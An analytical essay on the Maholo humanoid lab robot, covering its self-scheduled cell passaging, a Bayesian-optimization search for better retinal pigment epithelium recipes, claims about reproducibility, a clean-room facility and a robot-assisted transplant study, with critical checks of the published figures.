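Earlier machines could passage cells on a timetable. *Long-term maintenance of human induced pluripotent stem cells* (Konagaya, Ando and colleagues, 2015) describes one that changed the medium every day and passaged iPS cells every three days, at times users set on a touch screen. It ran for 20 passages, or about two months. But cells do not always grow at the same speed, so a machine on a fixed timetable can passage them too early or too late.

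Ochiai and colleagues wanted the timing to follow the cells. At each 12-hourly check, the microscope captured 26 neighbouring images covering about 40% of the well. One program found the edges of the cells and calculated how much of the area they covered. A second fitted the measurements to a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as the well fills up:

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

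N₀ is the density at the start, r is the growth rate and K is the maximum density, which the researchers set to 1 (a full well). The program fitted N₀ and r to the measurements. It gave measurements from before the latest passage a tenth of the weight of newer ones, and those from before the previous passage a hundredth, so that the prediction mostly reflected recent growth.

The time at which the cells will reach a target density N* then follows from the same equation:

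t = (1/r) ln[(1/N₀ − 1) / (1/N* − 1)]

For example, cells that start at 20% density and have a growth rate of 1 per day will reach 80% after about 2.8 days. The software scheduled the passage for that time and updated the schedule after each new set of images. If two jobs clashed, imaging a plate took priority over passaging one.

Another program kept a list of plates and tubes. Before each passage, it found a fresh plate and enough reagent, added these details to the robot's instructions and subtracted what the robot would use. When the first bottle of medium ran low, it switched to the second. The program did small versions of the jobs that the 2025 paper gives to its labware and central managers, and it did them with a real robot.

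The researchers ran the system twice, with different target densities.

| | 80% target | 60% target |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 192 hours (8 days) | 159 hours (6 days 15 hours) |
| Passages | 8 | 7 |
| Observations | 39 | 33 |
| Robot jobs | 95 | 82 |
| Jobs between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. | 45 | 45 |
| Average density at passage | 82.3% | 59.8% |
| Pauses for people to replace faulty labware | None reported | 3 |

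The longest unattended run was therefore eight days. Koichi Takahashi, the senior author of the 2021 study, gives a figure of ten days in *Optimizing Cell Culture with Humanoid Robotic Biology*, in Lab Manager. He cites the study for this figure, but neither of its runs lasted that long.

The paper says the 60% run proceeded without human intervention, but the system stopped three times after detecting defective labware and prompted people to replace it. The replacements did not spoil the experiment, and a laboratory might reasonably count the run as a success. Still, "unattended" describes the whole run only loosely, because people had to step in between shorter unattended runs. The 80% run, with 95 jobs and no errors attributed to the system, is better evidence of unattended operation.

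People also did preparatory work before either run began. They seeded the first cells by hand and built and tested 31 robot jobs. They filled the tubes, put them in the refrigerator, loaded the plates and entered the location of each item in the software. They apparently supplied eight fresh plates, and each passage needed one, so the eight-passage run may have ended because the plates ran out.

The cells were also easy to culture. The researchers chose HEK293A, a line of human embryonic kidney cells, partly because it sticks firmly to the plastic and grows in a single layer that is simple to measure. It also grows so fast that the cells need passaging before their medium needs changing, so the researchers didn't have to program a medium change. The iPS cells in the 2015 study were more demanding, and the machine cultured them for much longer. The length of a run is not a good measure of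 how autonomous a system is.

In 2021, the software decided only the timing of one step. It predicted that timing quite well, with an average error of 1.8 hours at the 80% target and 0.1 hours at the 60% target, although individual predictions were often off by two or three hours in either direction. The robot took about 31 minutes per passage, compared with about 35 for people in another study. It made individual movements more slowly than a person, but the researchers made up the time by simplifying the protocol, for instance by leaving out the centrifuge.

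Five of the study's authors, including Kanda and Natsume, were employees, executives or stakeholders of Robotic Biology Institute, which sells Maholo. The study is still the strongest published demonstration that the robot can work for days without anyone intervening. The center in Tokyo does not appear to have published a comparable figure for any of its ten robots.

### When something goes wrong at night

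In the 2021 system, the Maholo robot used sensors to check certain steps, such as whether it had opened a tube or picked up a pipette tip. If a step failed, it reported an error and tried again, and after a second failure it aborted the operation. Retrying makes sense when a tip has not attached properly, but it would not help if Maholo dropped a plate of cells overnight.

The 2025 paper suggests that a better system might prompt the user to choose between cancelling the experiment and continuing with the remaining plates. If the user cancelled, the system would clean up and throw away the samples. Otherwise, it would delete the steps meant for the lost plate and continue. The appendix lists a simpler option, interrupting the work and calling someone, as a suitable response to a dropped sample.

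The room is empty, but a person is still involved, and deciding whether to continue after an accident may require scientific judgment. Losing one of eight identical plates is a nuisance, but if the lost plate was the untreated control for the others, the rest may not be worth continuing. The user could give the software a rule in advance, but only for accidents that somebody had thought of.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, already works roughly like this. It uses robots and AI to make and test new materials, and its experiments run past midnight with nobody there. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or a missing ingredient stops the work, and the robots cannot always reset themselves. A sleeping graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, look through the cameras and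 try to fix the problem. The laboratory is unstaffed in the sense that nobody is in it, but a student who logs in is attending the run, and being on call at night is work.

An empty reagent bottle should be easier to handle, because the software can predict it. The 2021 system had a second bottle of medium ready and tracked how much was left by subtracting what it used from the amounts people had initially entered. If somebody had only half filled a tube, the record would have been wrong from the start. Cameras or scales could catch that mistake, which is one reason the 2025 paper emphasizes sensing so heavily. Once the last bottle is empty, a new one has to be brought in. Unless another machine can fetch and open it, a person has to do so, and the cells may have to wait until morning.

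Contamination is the most awkward case because it may not stop the robot. Bacteria in a well do not prevent a pipette tip from attaching or an incubator door from opening, so every command could succeed even though the experiment was already useless. Passaging the cells would also move some of the bacteria to a fresh plate, and a shared bottle of medium might spread them further.

Ochiai and colleagues found no contamination in either run, but their software assessed only how much of the well the cells covered. The researchers note that human experts also consider the acidity of the medium and whether cells are alive or dead. The 2021 software had no specific check for bacteria, though contamination might have produced a strange growth curve that somebody watching the software's web page could have noticed.

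Tests of robot hands have revealed a similar problem. In June 2026, a test called Labimus had humanoid hands do precise chemistry, with weighing tolerances in thousandths of a gram. According to *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*, the test found that completing a task did not always mean performing an operation that would be valid in an experiment. An error log records the tasks a robot fails to complete but is much less useful for those completed badly.

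### Progress in 2026

RIKEN treats the self-maintaining laboratory as unfinished. The BioMed Circus essayist relays a March 2026 RIKEN article in which the researchers describe a paradox in which people spend more time looking after robots as more experiments are automated. The article compares this to a rice cooker, which cooks the rice but needs a person to add the rice and water. The group wants sensors to track the stock and the condition of the equipment, and wants the laboratory to fix minor faults without help. It aims to achieve this in a single room by March 2028, the end of the 2027 fiscal year. The Tokyo center opened two years before that target date.

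Most of the progress so far has been in planning. Haruka Ozaki of the University of Tsukuba, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, had already worked on a method for scheduling laboratory instruments when samples cannot wait too long between steps. The university gave the example of robots that move cells between machines and must not leave them exposed for too long. Good scheduling handles part of the care the cells need, but somebody still has to supply the steps and the time limits.

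Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, has gone further in turning requests into steps. At a conference in Boston in February 2026, it invited visitors to type suggestions for experiments in ordinary sentences. By that afternoon, its modular robot carts were running dozens of experiments at once, according to Scientific American. If this works routinely, it would remove much of the programming that biologists find hardest. It is unclear how much Ginkgo's staff helped turn the suggestions into running experiments, or who loaded the carts.

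Ginkgo has also let an OpenAI system write the recipes for making a protein, which scientists normally write before handing the work to a robot. The company's founders told NPR that people must still provide the right questions and constraints (Michigan Public, 2026). So people still decide what to do, even when software designs the individual experiments.

AI still has difficulty adapting protocols to a real laboratory. The BioMed Circus essay describes one company's test, based on changes that scientists had made to published protocols to get them to work. The best model scored 59.2% and the next 47.1%. The models tended to overlook calibration, impurities and differences in technique. A model that scored 59% would be a useful adviser to somebody who knows the experiment well, but that score would be a poor basis for letting a central manager rewrite protocols overnight unchecked.

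The A-Lab's researchers once had to attach a fake finger to a commercial machine so that their robots could press its start button. Protocols usually leave out small physical repairs and adaptations like this. At the Innovative Genomics Institute, also in Berkeley, only one automation engineer and one microbiologist run a million-dollar system that isolates microbes from the guts of cattle. The institute's director describes the robots as "an assist".

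### Who is responsible

Responsibility is the easiest of the four meanings to overlook, because headlines rarely mention it. If a Maholo robot ruins a researcher's cells overnight, some person or institution has to replace them and explain the loss to whoever paid for the work.

At the Tokyo center, responsibility for a failed experiment may depend on how the researcher arranged it. If a user orders cells from the menu and the robot loses them, the center seems responsible, since its staff chose the program and prepared the machine. If an experienced user books the robot and runs a faulty program, the user is more likely at fault. Responsibility is harder to assign when staff adapt a program for someone else's project, because the biologist may not understand the robot and the staff may not know how delicate the cells are. The terms of use will need to cover responsibility, whom to call at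 night, and who may abandon an experiment.

Good records would help settle such disputes. Unlike the preprint, the journal version of the 2025 paper includes a passage on keeping the laboratory visibly under human oversight. The system would log its important decisions and the reasons for them, and people would be able to intervene or confirm a choice. Maholo's existing log is a start, but a useful record would also have to include who filled each bottle and loaded each plate, because a mistake made in the afternoon may not show up until the middle of the night.

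Researchers remain responsible for their conclusions even when robots run the experiments unattended. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported in Nature that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days, with robots working through the night and no one in the room. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims. The researchers had to answer these criticisms, and a correction to the paper followed.

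## How software chose the experiments in the Kobe stem-cell search

*Automating the practice of science* (2025) lists the A-Lab as an example of closed-loop experimentation, in which software reads the results of one round of experiments and chooses the next. A robot that runs a fixed program does not do this, however long it works unattended. It could try 48 recipes in one night, but a person would have to choose all 48 beforehand and study the results before choosing more.

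The self-scheduling Maholo of 2021 came a little closer, but its software only timed the passages and did not look for a better protocol.

A closed loop can run without a robot, with a person doing the pipetting while software picks the recipes. Kanda and colleagues told the reviewers of their 2022 paper that their method should also work with other culture machines "(or even humans)" if they are accurate and reliable enough.

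That paper, published in the journal eLife, is the main demonstration of a closed loop by people who are now at the Tokyo center. They did the work in Kobe and published it more than three years before the center existed. Robots had already closed the loop in other fields. A machine called Adam identified which yeast genes encode certain enzymes, and the Liverpool robot chemist searched for photocatalysts. According to the 2022 press release from RIKEN and JST, nobody had closed the loop for the differentiation of iPS cells (their development into a particular cell type), because small differences in handling can change the quality of the cells and each attempt takes weeks or months.

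### The recipe and its score

The researchers wanted to find a better way for Maholo to turn iPS cells into RPE cells. The robot's part of the protocol took 40 days. Maholo seeded the cells, treated them for six days with a chemical that prepares them to change, and passaged them on the day the researchers labeled day 0. It then changed the medium repeatedly until day 32 while the cells differentiated and matured. Each round used eight six-well plates, so 48 cultures could grow at once.

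The researchers needed a single score for how well each culture had done. iPS cells are colourless, but RPE cells make the pigment melanin and turn brown. On day 34 they photographed the plates, and a program calculated the share of each well's area that was darker than a fixed threshold. A score of 0.40 means pigmented cells covered 40% of the well.

First, the robot ran the usual manual recipe in all 48 wells, varying only the time in trypsin, the enzyme that loosens the cells. Every well had 20 minutes at 37°C and then between 8 and 23 minutes at room temperature. The scores depended on the time at room temperature, averaging 0.44 in wells with 14 minutes and 0.33 in wells with 23 minutes.

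All 48 wells produced brown cells, but too few of them. Kanda and colleagues conclude that it is hard to describe every physical detail of an experiment, including human movements that nobody records. Another possible reason, given in the press release, is that the best conditions for a robot may differ from those for a person.

The researchers then chose seven settings to vary:

| Setting | Stage | Range |
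|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the preparatory chemical | Before passage | 0–505 nanomolar |
| Days with that chemical | Before passage | 1–6 |
| Trypsin time at room temperature | Passage | 5–23 minutes, in steps of 3 |
| Pipetting speed when detaching cells | Passage | 10–100 mm per second |
| Area of the well to pipette over | Passage | Short or long |
| Days taken to lower a serum substitute from 20% to 10% | Differentiation | 1–19 |
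| Days with three other chemicals | Differentiation | 3–19 |

Because a robot's pipetting speed is already a number, software can vary it as easily as a concentration.

The seven settings allow about 200 million combinations. At 48 combinations every 40 days, testing them all would take more than 450,000 years. The problem is common in stem-cell work. *Directing stem cell differentiation by chromatin state approximation* (2026) notes that the number of possible protocols grows exponentially with the number of variations.

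### How Bayesian optimization works

Bayesian optimization builds a model of how settings affect a score and uses it to pick the most promising settings to try next. It usually tests one recipe, updates the model and then chooses another. Each culture took 40 days, so testing 144 recipes one at a time would have taken almost 16 years. Kanda and colleagues used a batch version, which chooses a round of recipes before seeing any of that round's results.

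The software began each choice with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a score for every untested recipe and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that similar recipes have similar scores. The researchers measured the similarity of two recipes, x and x′, as

k(x, x′) = exp[−½ Σ((xₘ − x′ₘ)/lₘ)²]

Here xₘ is the value of setting m in one recipe and x′ₘ is its value in the other. The length scale lₘ describes how far a setting can change before one result predicts another poorly. Two recipes that differ in a single setting have a similarity of 0.61 if the difference is one length scale and 0.01 if it is three. The software fitted the length scales to the data, so a setting that hardly affected the score would get a long length scale.

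The predicted score is a weighted combination of the past scores:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

The list y contains the past scores, k(x) contains the new recipe's similarity to each tested recipe, and K contains the tested recipes' similarities to one another. I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the noise variance, which measures how much the score varies between wells given the same treatment. The researchers estimated from the first 48 wells that the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.06. Another formula gives the prediction's uncertainty, s, which is small near tested recipes and grows with distance from them.

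Next comes the acquisition function, which rates how useful it would be to test each recipe. The Kobe software used expected improvement, the average amount by which a recipe should beat the best score so far, counting any result below the best as zero:

EI = (μ − b)Φ(Z) + sφ(Z), where Z = (μ − b)/s

In this formula, b is the best score so far, and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and density of the standard normal distribution. (The paper's appendix swaps μ and b, which would suit a search for the lowest score.) A recipe can rate highly because its predicted score is high or because its score is very uncertain.

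A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose that only one setting matters, the number of days the cells spend with a chemical, and that the best score so far is 0.60. The model makes these predictions for three untested values:

| Days | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Expected improvement | After choosing 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.040 | Already chosen |
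| 15 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.037 | 0.015 |

The software chooses 14 days first. The predicted score for 14 days is below the current best, but it is so uncertain that the real score could be much higher. Four days would probably bring a small improvement and has little chance of bringing a large one.

The runner-up is 15 days, but testing it alongside 14 would be almost a waste of a well, since the two results would probably be similar. The software therefore applies a penalty to recipes close to one it has already chosen. Suppose the score never changes by more than 0.05 per day. If 14 days really does score 0.50, nothing within two days of it can beat 0.60. The prediction of 0.50 might be wrong, so the software reduces the ratings of the neighbours without ruling them out. It multiplies each one by

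Φ[(Ld + μⱼ − b)/sⱼ]

where L is the steepest slope, d is the distance from the chosen recipe j, and μⱼ and sⱼ are that recipe's predicted score and uncertainty. At 15 days the multiplier is 0.40, and at 4 days it is 0.98. The second choice is therefore 4 days.

In Kobe, the software repeated this cycle of choosing and penalizing until it had recipes for 48 wells. The researchers then replaced two of those recipes with the previous round's top two as a check.

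The software treated trypsin time differently because Maholo could use only six fixed times per plate, three minutes apart. After each round, the software could shift all six up or down by three minutes if this raised the total expected improvement by at least 5%.

Before spending months on real cells, the researchers tested the method on a computer, using an invented problem with seven settings. When the noise was similar to Maholo's, the method found good settings faster than random choice. With about six times as much noise, it was no better than random. This is a good reason to pair such software with a consistent robot, although a very consistent person might do as well.

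### Three rounds of experiments

Software did not choose the first round in any meaningful sense. With no earlier results to learn from, it picked 47 recipes at random, and the researchers added the standard one for comparison. An equipment error spoiled one well. The results of the three rounds were as follows, with medians worked out from the scores in the paper:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
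|---|---|---|---|
| Source of recipes | 47 random, 1 standard | 46 from the model, 2 repeats | 46 from the model, 2 repeats |
| Wells with a score | 47 | 48 | 48 |
| Best score | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Median score | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

The median random recipe produced almost no pigmented cells, and nine wells scored 0.00. By round 3 the median recipe was far better than the standard one. Four wells still scored 0.06 or less, so the model was sometimes badly wrong.

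The best scores are less impressive, because the random round had already reached 0.86. The top score in round 2, 0.83, probably came from a repeat of that same recipe. According to the paper's methods, repeats took the same plate positions as the originals, and the top score in both rounds came from well 1 of plate 8. If so, the best new recipe in round 2 scored 0.66, below three of the random ones.

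The same recipe should also have gone into round 3, where well 1 of plate 8 scored 0.73. Its two repeats would then average 0.78, about as good as the recipes that eventually won. A researcher who tested the random recipes and then just repeated the best one might therefore have gotten much of the improvement in half the time.

That would have been partly luck, since only four of the random recipes beat the average of the first 48 wells. The later rounds also produced many good recipes instead of one, which is useful if some turn out to have other faults. But the researchers did not compare the software with a random search or with recipes chosen by experts, so it is hard to tell how much the model helped.

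Kanda and colleagues also report that 26 other conditions in round 3 beat the best of round 2, but the scores they list do not support this. Only eight round 3 conditions, including the winner, scored above round 2's best of 0.83, and four more equaled it to two decimal places.

### The retest and the "88%" figure

Nearly every recipe had been tested in only one well. The researchers therefore retested the top five from round 3, together with the recipe they had used before the search, and scored three wells of each. The old recipe averaged 0.43. The five new ones averaged 0.71, 0.72, 0.76, 0.79 and 0.81. All five were significantly better than the old recipe, but the differences among them were not statistically significant.

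The same five recipes had scored between 0.88 and 0.91 in round 3. A drop like this is normal when people pick the highest of many noisy measurements, because the top scorers tend to have been both good and lucky, and the luck does not carry over to the next test.

The effect can be large even with a consistent robot. If 25 recipes all had a true score of 0.79, and each was tested in one well with Maholo's estimated noise of 0.06, the highest reading would be about 0.91 on average. The retest averages appear to be listed in order of each recipe's place in round 3. If so, the retest exactly reversed the round 3 ranking, and the winner, which had scored 0.91, had the lowest retest average, 0.71.

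The standard recipe's score also varied. In the first experiment, it averaged 0.44 across the eight wells with the best trypsin time, but its single well in round 1 scored 0.63. The difference is about three times the estimated noise, so conditions may have differed between rounds in ways the model did not account for.

The paper's headline result, "88% better", compares the highest retest average, 0.81, with the old recipe's 0.43. That figure is fair for the best of the five, but the average of all five is 76% better than the old recipe. If the winner of round 3 did score 0.71, its improvement was 65%. Any of these would be a substantial gain, roughly from two-fifths of the well's area to three-quarters.

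The 88% improvement is relative to Maholo running the manual recipe. The paper gives no score for cultures grown by hand, so although the study showed that software could make the robot much better at this task, it did not show that the robot was better than a skilled person. *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering* (2025) wrongly describes the 88% as an improvement over the best manual cultures.

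The search tested 139 different recipes, of which the model chose 92. The other headline figure, "143 different conditions in 111 days", also counts four repeats. Three rounds of 48 wells make 144, and the equipment error reduced this to 143.

The paper does not explain the 111 days, but the number is probably three-fifths of the 185 days in the robot's log. The log covers five rounds of equal size, made up of the first experiment, the three search rounds and the retest. That makes 37 days per round, slightly less than the 40 to 45 days the paper gives elsewhere, so the 111 days may leave out some days when the robot was not working.

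The researchers grew 216 cultures over the whole study: 48 in the first experiment, 144 in the search and 24 in the retest. Each took 40 days, for a total of 8,640 days of culture, but the robot completed them in 185 days by growing many at once. It was operating for 995 hours of that time.

### What people still decided

According to the press release, people with specialist knowledge chose the process, the range of the search and the score. Its statement that the system finds better conditions without human involvement therefore applies only to the choice of the next recipes.

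The researchers made the search much easier by using earlier studies, expert advice and simulations to pick seven settings out of a very large number. They could also have varied the type of medium, other chemicals or the order of the steps. The software searched only among these seven settings, so it could not have found that another setting mattered more or that a different protocol would work better.

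The choice of score was just as important, because the software optimizes whatever score it is given. Pigmentation is a sensible measure, and clinical teams check it before a transplant, but they also check which genes the cells use and what they secrete. The score measures how much of the well is darker than the threshold, not how dark the cells are, so a recipe could raise it without making individual cells any better.

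The eLife reviewers asked Kanda and colleagues to compare the pigmentation scores with their other measures of quality. The researchers replied that this would require analyzing single cells, because each dish contains both pigmented and unpigmented cells. They also knew of no way to reduce all the relevant biology to the single number their software would need.

After the search, the researchers tested some of the cells and found marker genes and secreted proteins typical of RPE cells. These findings suggest that the recipes had produced the right kind of brown cells, but they don't show whether the cells are clean and safe enough for patients.

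People also did much of the manual work. They thawed the iPS cells a week before the robot started, then grew and counted them and delivered them to its booth. For each medium change from day 1 to day 19, they prepared 12 tubes of liquid. On day 33 they took the plates out and changed the medium by hand, and the next day they washed and photographed the cells.

Although Maholo had its own microscope, people took the photographs with an ordinary digital camera on a fixed mount, according to the paper's methods. The loop therefore needed a person once per round, although the scoring was automatic. Sebastian (2022), in *Implementing robotics and artificial intelligence*, a commentary by one of the paper's reviewers, instead describes the robot's built-in imaging system as the source of the images. Sebastian calls the study one of the best examples of its kind, but thinks the platform needs improvement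 before it can handle the whole process.

The software, like the robot, involved commercial interests. The six authors who worked on the software were all employees or executives of Epistra, a Japanese company, and Koichi Takahashi owned shares in it. The researchers did publish their code and the score of every well, so their claims can be checked in this much detail.

In RIKEN's account of the study (2022), Kanda calls it "a mistake" to see robots and AI as replacements for people, and wants them to take over the repetitive trial and error that does not require thinking. The Kobe search fits that description. The software was useful because people had already turned the vague problem of how to grow better retinal cells into a precise one with seven settings and a score.

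### Closed loops in cell biology in 2025 and 2026

Takahashi's group has since built a prototype laboratory in Kobe with about ten robots of different types. A JST booklet from March 2025 describes software there that analyses the shape and movement of cells, sets the conditions for the next experiment and has a robot run it. The booklet gives no scores or comparisons, so the 2022 paper is still much stronger evidence.

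The booklet also describes a course at Keio University in which students mix coloured liquids to match a target colour. They first work by trial and error, and then a small liquid handler does the same task using Bayesian optimization, repeating the experiment for several hours until it finds the best mixture. The Kobe search used similar mathematics, but each round took 40 days, while the liquid handler can complete many rounds in an afternoon.

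Bacteria are also much faster to work with than stem cells. Spannenkrebs, Eiermann and colleagues (*Closing the loop*, 2025) developed software that lets a robotic platform test bacteria, learn from the results and adjust how it switches on their genes. They explain that robots already collect data quickly, but people often still have to compile and analyse it before reprogramming the machines. Many laboratories may therefore need to automate ordinary data handling, not find a cleverer way to choose experiments.

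Later work on automated stem-cell culture has not always involved searching for new recipes. Bogoniewski, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Driven Automated Culture Reveals Similar Performance of mTeSR+ and StemFlex*, compared two commercial media and found that stem cells grew similarly well in both. The result is useful to a laboratory deciding which to buy, but comparing two products is a much smaller problem than searching through 200 million combinations.

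A more ambitious approach would let software change the settings while the cells are growing. In Kobe, the software fixed all seven settings at the start of a round and received no results until day 34. If a culture was clearly failing by day 10, it still went through the remaining weeks of the same treatment.

Reinforcement learning, in which software learns a series of actions from feedback, could in principle respond at each stage. *Artificial Intelligence as a Catalyst for Cell-Based Therapies in Retinal Disease*, a review from October 2026, describes one such system, DiRL, which chooses a sequence of genetic changes to steer cells towards a desired type. It beat random choices 69% of the time, but the test ran entirely on a computer, using data from earlier experiments. DiRL has not been tested with the contamination, uneven wells and 40-day waits of a real culture.

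## Whether robots make experiments more reproducible

In the Kobe search, results varied even between wells that the robot treated identically. The noise that Kanda and colleagues estimated was roughly 14% of the manual recipe's average score at its best trypsin time. This figure measures repeatability, which is how closely results agree when the same robot repeats the same experiment in the same laboratory.

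Reproducibility is stricter than repeatability, because another laboratory has to get the same result with its own equipment, staff and supplies. Neither guarantees that a result is correct. Suppose a pipette that should deliver 200 µL actually delivers 190. A robot using it will give every plate the same wrong dose, and the results will agree closely. A second laboratory with the same program and the same faulty model of pipette will get the same results. A slightly unsteady technician with an accurate pipette would get more scattered results, but their average would be closer to the truth.

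The Institute of Science Tokyo claims on the center's website that consistent robots help with biology's reproducibility problem, but it does not set out the reasoning. Pieced together from accounts of the Kobe work, the argument seems to be:

1. Much of the variation between experiments comes from human hands.
2. A robot repeats its movements exactly and logs them.
3. A laboratory can copy the robot's program to another site and run it there.
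4. Robots should therefore make experiments more reproducible.

The second premise is only about repeatability, so the conclusion depends heavily on the third.

### How much variation comes from hands

People who worked on the Kobe project believe the first premise. According to the 2025 JST booklet, technicians with different levels of skill got different cell yields from the same protocol. Masayo Takahashi (2026), in *Keeping the Light of Hope Alive*, blames unstable manufacturing on staff "each with different tendencies" who culture cells that are always changing. A notice to cell donors about a Kobe robot study, *ロボットを用いた治療用細胞製造の研究*, adds that people carry bacteria and that their physical condition can affect their work. These claims are plausible, but none of the three sources gives a measurement, such as a comparison of several technicians' yields.

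Hands are also only one source of variation. *Automated manufacturing for iPSC-derived retinal pigment epithelial cells* separates variation in manual work from disturbances in the environment and from differences in the inputs, meaning the starting cells, medium, reagents and vessels. A robot mainly reduces the manual part. If the three sources are independent, their variances add up:

σ² = σ²(environment) + σ²(inputs) + σ²(hands)

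In an invented case, the three standard deviations are 5, 8 and 6 percentage points of yield, and the total is 11.2 points. A perfect robot would remove the third, which comes from manual work, and leave a total of 9.4, only 16% less. If manual work contributed 15 points instead of 6, the total would be 17.7 and the same robot would cut it by nearly half. The benefit therefore depends on how large the manual part is, which the Kobe accounts do not report.

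The sum also counts all of a technician's day-to-day variation as noise, although some of it is correction. Cells from a new donor, or from the same stock after more passages, may come loose from the plastic sooner than the last lot. A person at a microscope can respond by stopping the trypsin early. A robot set to 14 minutes will handle both lots identically, and the results may differ more than if a person had done the work. The self-scheduling Maholo of 2021 avoided this problem for one step, the timing of passages, by varying its timetable.

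Using a robot also does not eliminate manual work, since people still mixed the medium for the Kobe search. If someone had added one of the chemicals at double strength, Maholo would have dispensed the faulty medium evenly across the plates that used it. The wells would still have given similar results, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

### Repeating a movement and copying a program

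The second premise is better supported, since few of Maholo's commands failed in Kobe. If two runs give different results, a researcher can also check the log to see whether the robot did the same thing both times.

Repeating the same movements doesn't always give the same results, though. The JST booklet describes an attempt to automate Hi-C, a method for mapping how DNA folds inside a cell. Hi-C takes about three days by hand, and only skilled technicians get stable results. The researchers automated the steps but still could not fully reproduce the result in every trial. This is useful evidence because it comes from the project's funder, which had no reason to play down a success.

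In the commentary on the Kobe search, Sebastian credits it with finding conditions that "repeatably" turn stem cells into retinal cells. The retest supports this only for a single robot. When Maholo first copied the manual protocol, the results were also repeatable, but the yield was too low to be useful.

JST also hopes that robots will reduce research misconduct. A detailed log would make it harder to invent an experiment, but it would not stop a researcher from leaving out runs that gave unwanted results.

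A more practical difficulty with copying a program is that a robot can return very precisely to the wrong point. Suppose a program recorded in Kobe sends the hand to a tube rack, but the rack in Tokyo is 3 mm further to the left. The Tokyo robot will miss the tube by 3 mm every time. Somebody therefore has to recalibrate the positions at each site, and again whenever equipment moves.

Toutai Mitsuyama's group at AIST has made this easier by scanning the real robot and correcting its virtual copy until the two matched to about 0.1 mm. That is probably accurate enough for most pipetting, so calibration seems tedious but not fundamentally difficult. Incubators and batches of pipette tips would still differ between sites.

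JST says the hospital in Kobe can use culture conditions found in the research laboratory without changing them, because both have the same kind of robot. This would be an advantage, since different people usually run basic research and clinical work, and skills can get lost in the handover. However, JST presents the transfer as a consequence of using the same robot and reports no experiment comparing cells that the two robots cultured under the same protocol.

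It may not be so simple. Even with one robot in one booth, the standard recipe's score rose between the first two Kobe experiments by more than the estimated noise explains. Results from two robots in different buildings, with different staff mixing the medium, could easily differ by more.

Even if two Maholos produced identical results, this would be a limited kind of reproducibility. Laboratories that share a robot, a program and a supplier have removed many of the differences that would normally test a finding. A finding about retinal cells should still hold when a different pipette is used. If it appears only on Maholos, other laboratories may reasonably suspect that it has more to do with the robot than with the cells. This hardly matters in manufacturing, where the aim is to make the same product every time, but it matters more for a research center whose users want to learn something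 general.

### The clean room in Kobe

The hardest test of Maholo's consistency so far has been in manufacturing. Cells for a transplant must be free of bacteria, and sterilizing them at the end would kill them, so the room has to stay clean throughout. People normally do this work in a cell processing facility, a clean room built for the purpose. *ヒューマノイドロボットは再生医療の現場へ* (RIKEN, Kobe City Eye Hospital and partners, 2023) announced the first such facility for a humanoid robot. Motoki Terada and colleagues described it in SLAS Technology the same year.

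The facility has three areas. The robot handles the cells in the innermost one, which has to meet grade A, the strictest of four levels of cleanliness. Operators control the robot and carry supplies in and out from the surrounding grade B area, which they enter through a grade C changing room. Fans push filtered air into the areas, and the researchers simulated the airflow before building anything. The simulation indicated that the stalest air in the robot's area would be behind the robot, but that even there fresh air would replace it about 20 times an hour.

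Next, they had Maholo culture cells in the real facility and looked for bacteria at 33 points inside and outside it. They sampled the air, collected particles that settled from it, and tested surfaces by pressing nutrient jelly against them or swabbing them. The limits are in colony-forming units, the number of bacteria that grow into visible colonies. The researchers also had to work out by trial and error how the operators should move and what they should do, because people could still contaminate the facility even though a robot handled the cells.

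The final test was a ten-day culture of RPE cells made from iPS cells. (JST's English account calls it "iPS cell culture".) The researchers used the same cells, protocol and quality tests as in an earlier clinical study, and programmed movements equivalent to those of human operators. The quality tests covered the share of living cells, cell density and sterility, and all the results were within the limits.

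This is good evidence that the room was clean enough and that Maholo could grow cells fit for a patient, but much weaker evidence that it does so consistently. The 2023 announcement gives no values for cell survival or density, and none for a technician's cultures to compare them with. Batches with 91% and 99% of their cells alive would both pass a 90% limit, so a pass doesn't show how much batches vary. The announcement also describes only one ten-day culture, and a process with a 10% chance of failing would usually pass a single test. It would take 29 passes in a row to rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence.

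The organizations involved also had a stake in the outcome. The partners included RBI, which sells Maholo, and Dai-Dan, which makes the clean-room unit. Masayo Takahashi, one of the two corresponding authors, runs VC Cell Therapy, which develops the treatment.

### One patient with robot-cultured cells

Japan's health ministry approved a clinical study using the facility in February 2022, but allowed the robot to do only some of the work of culturing RPE cells after thawing. The first patient had undergone surgery by 9 December. The JST booklet calls this the world's first transplant of cells cultured by a humanoid robot.

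*Transplant of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Retinal Pigment Epithelium Strips* (Sakai, Mandai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the three patients in the study. For each patient, the team thawed RPE cells and cultured them for 12 to 15 days, with fresh medium every two or three days. Maholo changed the medium for the first patient's cells, which would be about four to seven times on that schedule, and people changed it by hand for the other two. The cells then spent two days in grooves 2 mm wide, where they formed strips of about 150,000 cells that a surgeon could inject under the retina.

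The robot's contribution was quite small. The frozen cells came from a stock made for an earlier clinical study, so neither Maholo nor the recipes from the software search had turned them from iPS cells into RPE cells. Kanda's 2025 abstract says the group brought robots and AI to "the entire spectrum from basic to clinical research in cell culture". In the results published so far, the clinical part consists of several medium changes for one person.

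| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium changes | Maholo | By hand | By hand |
| Disease | Dry age-related macular degeneration | Retinitis pigmentosa | Retinitis pigmentosa |
| Strips transplanted | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reduction in damaged area after a year | 0.27 mm² | 1.39 mm² | 0.75 mm² |
| Vision questionnaire, before and after | 45.1, 54.9 | 27.6, 25.0 | 38.1, 31.7 |
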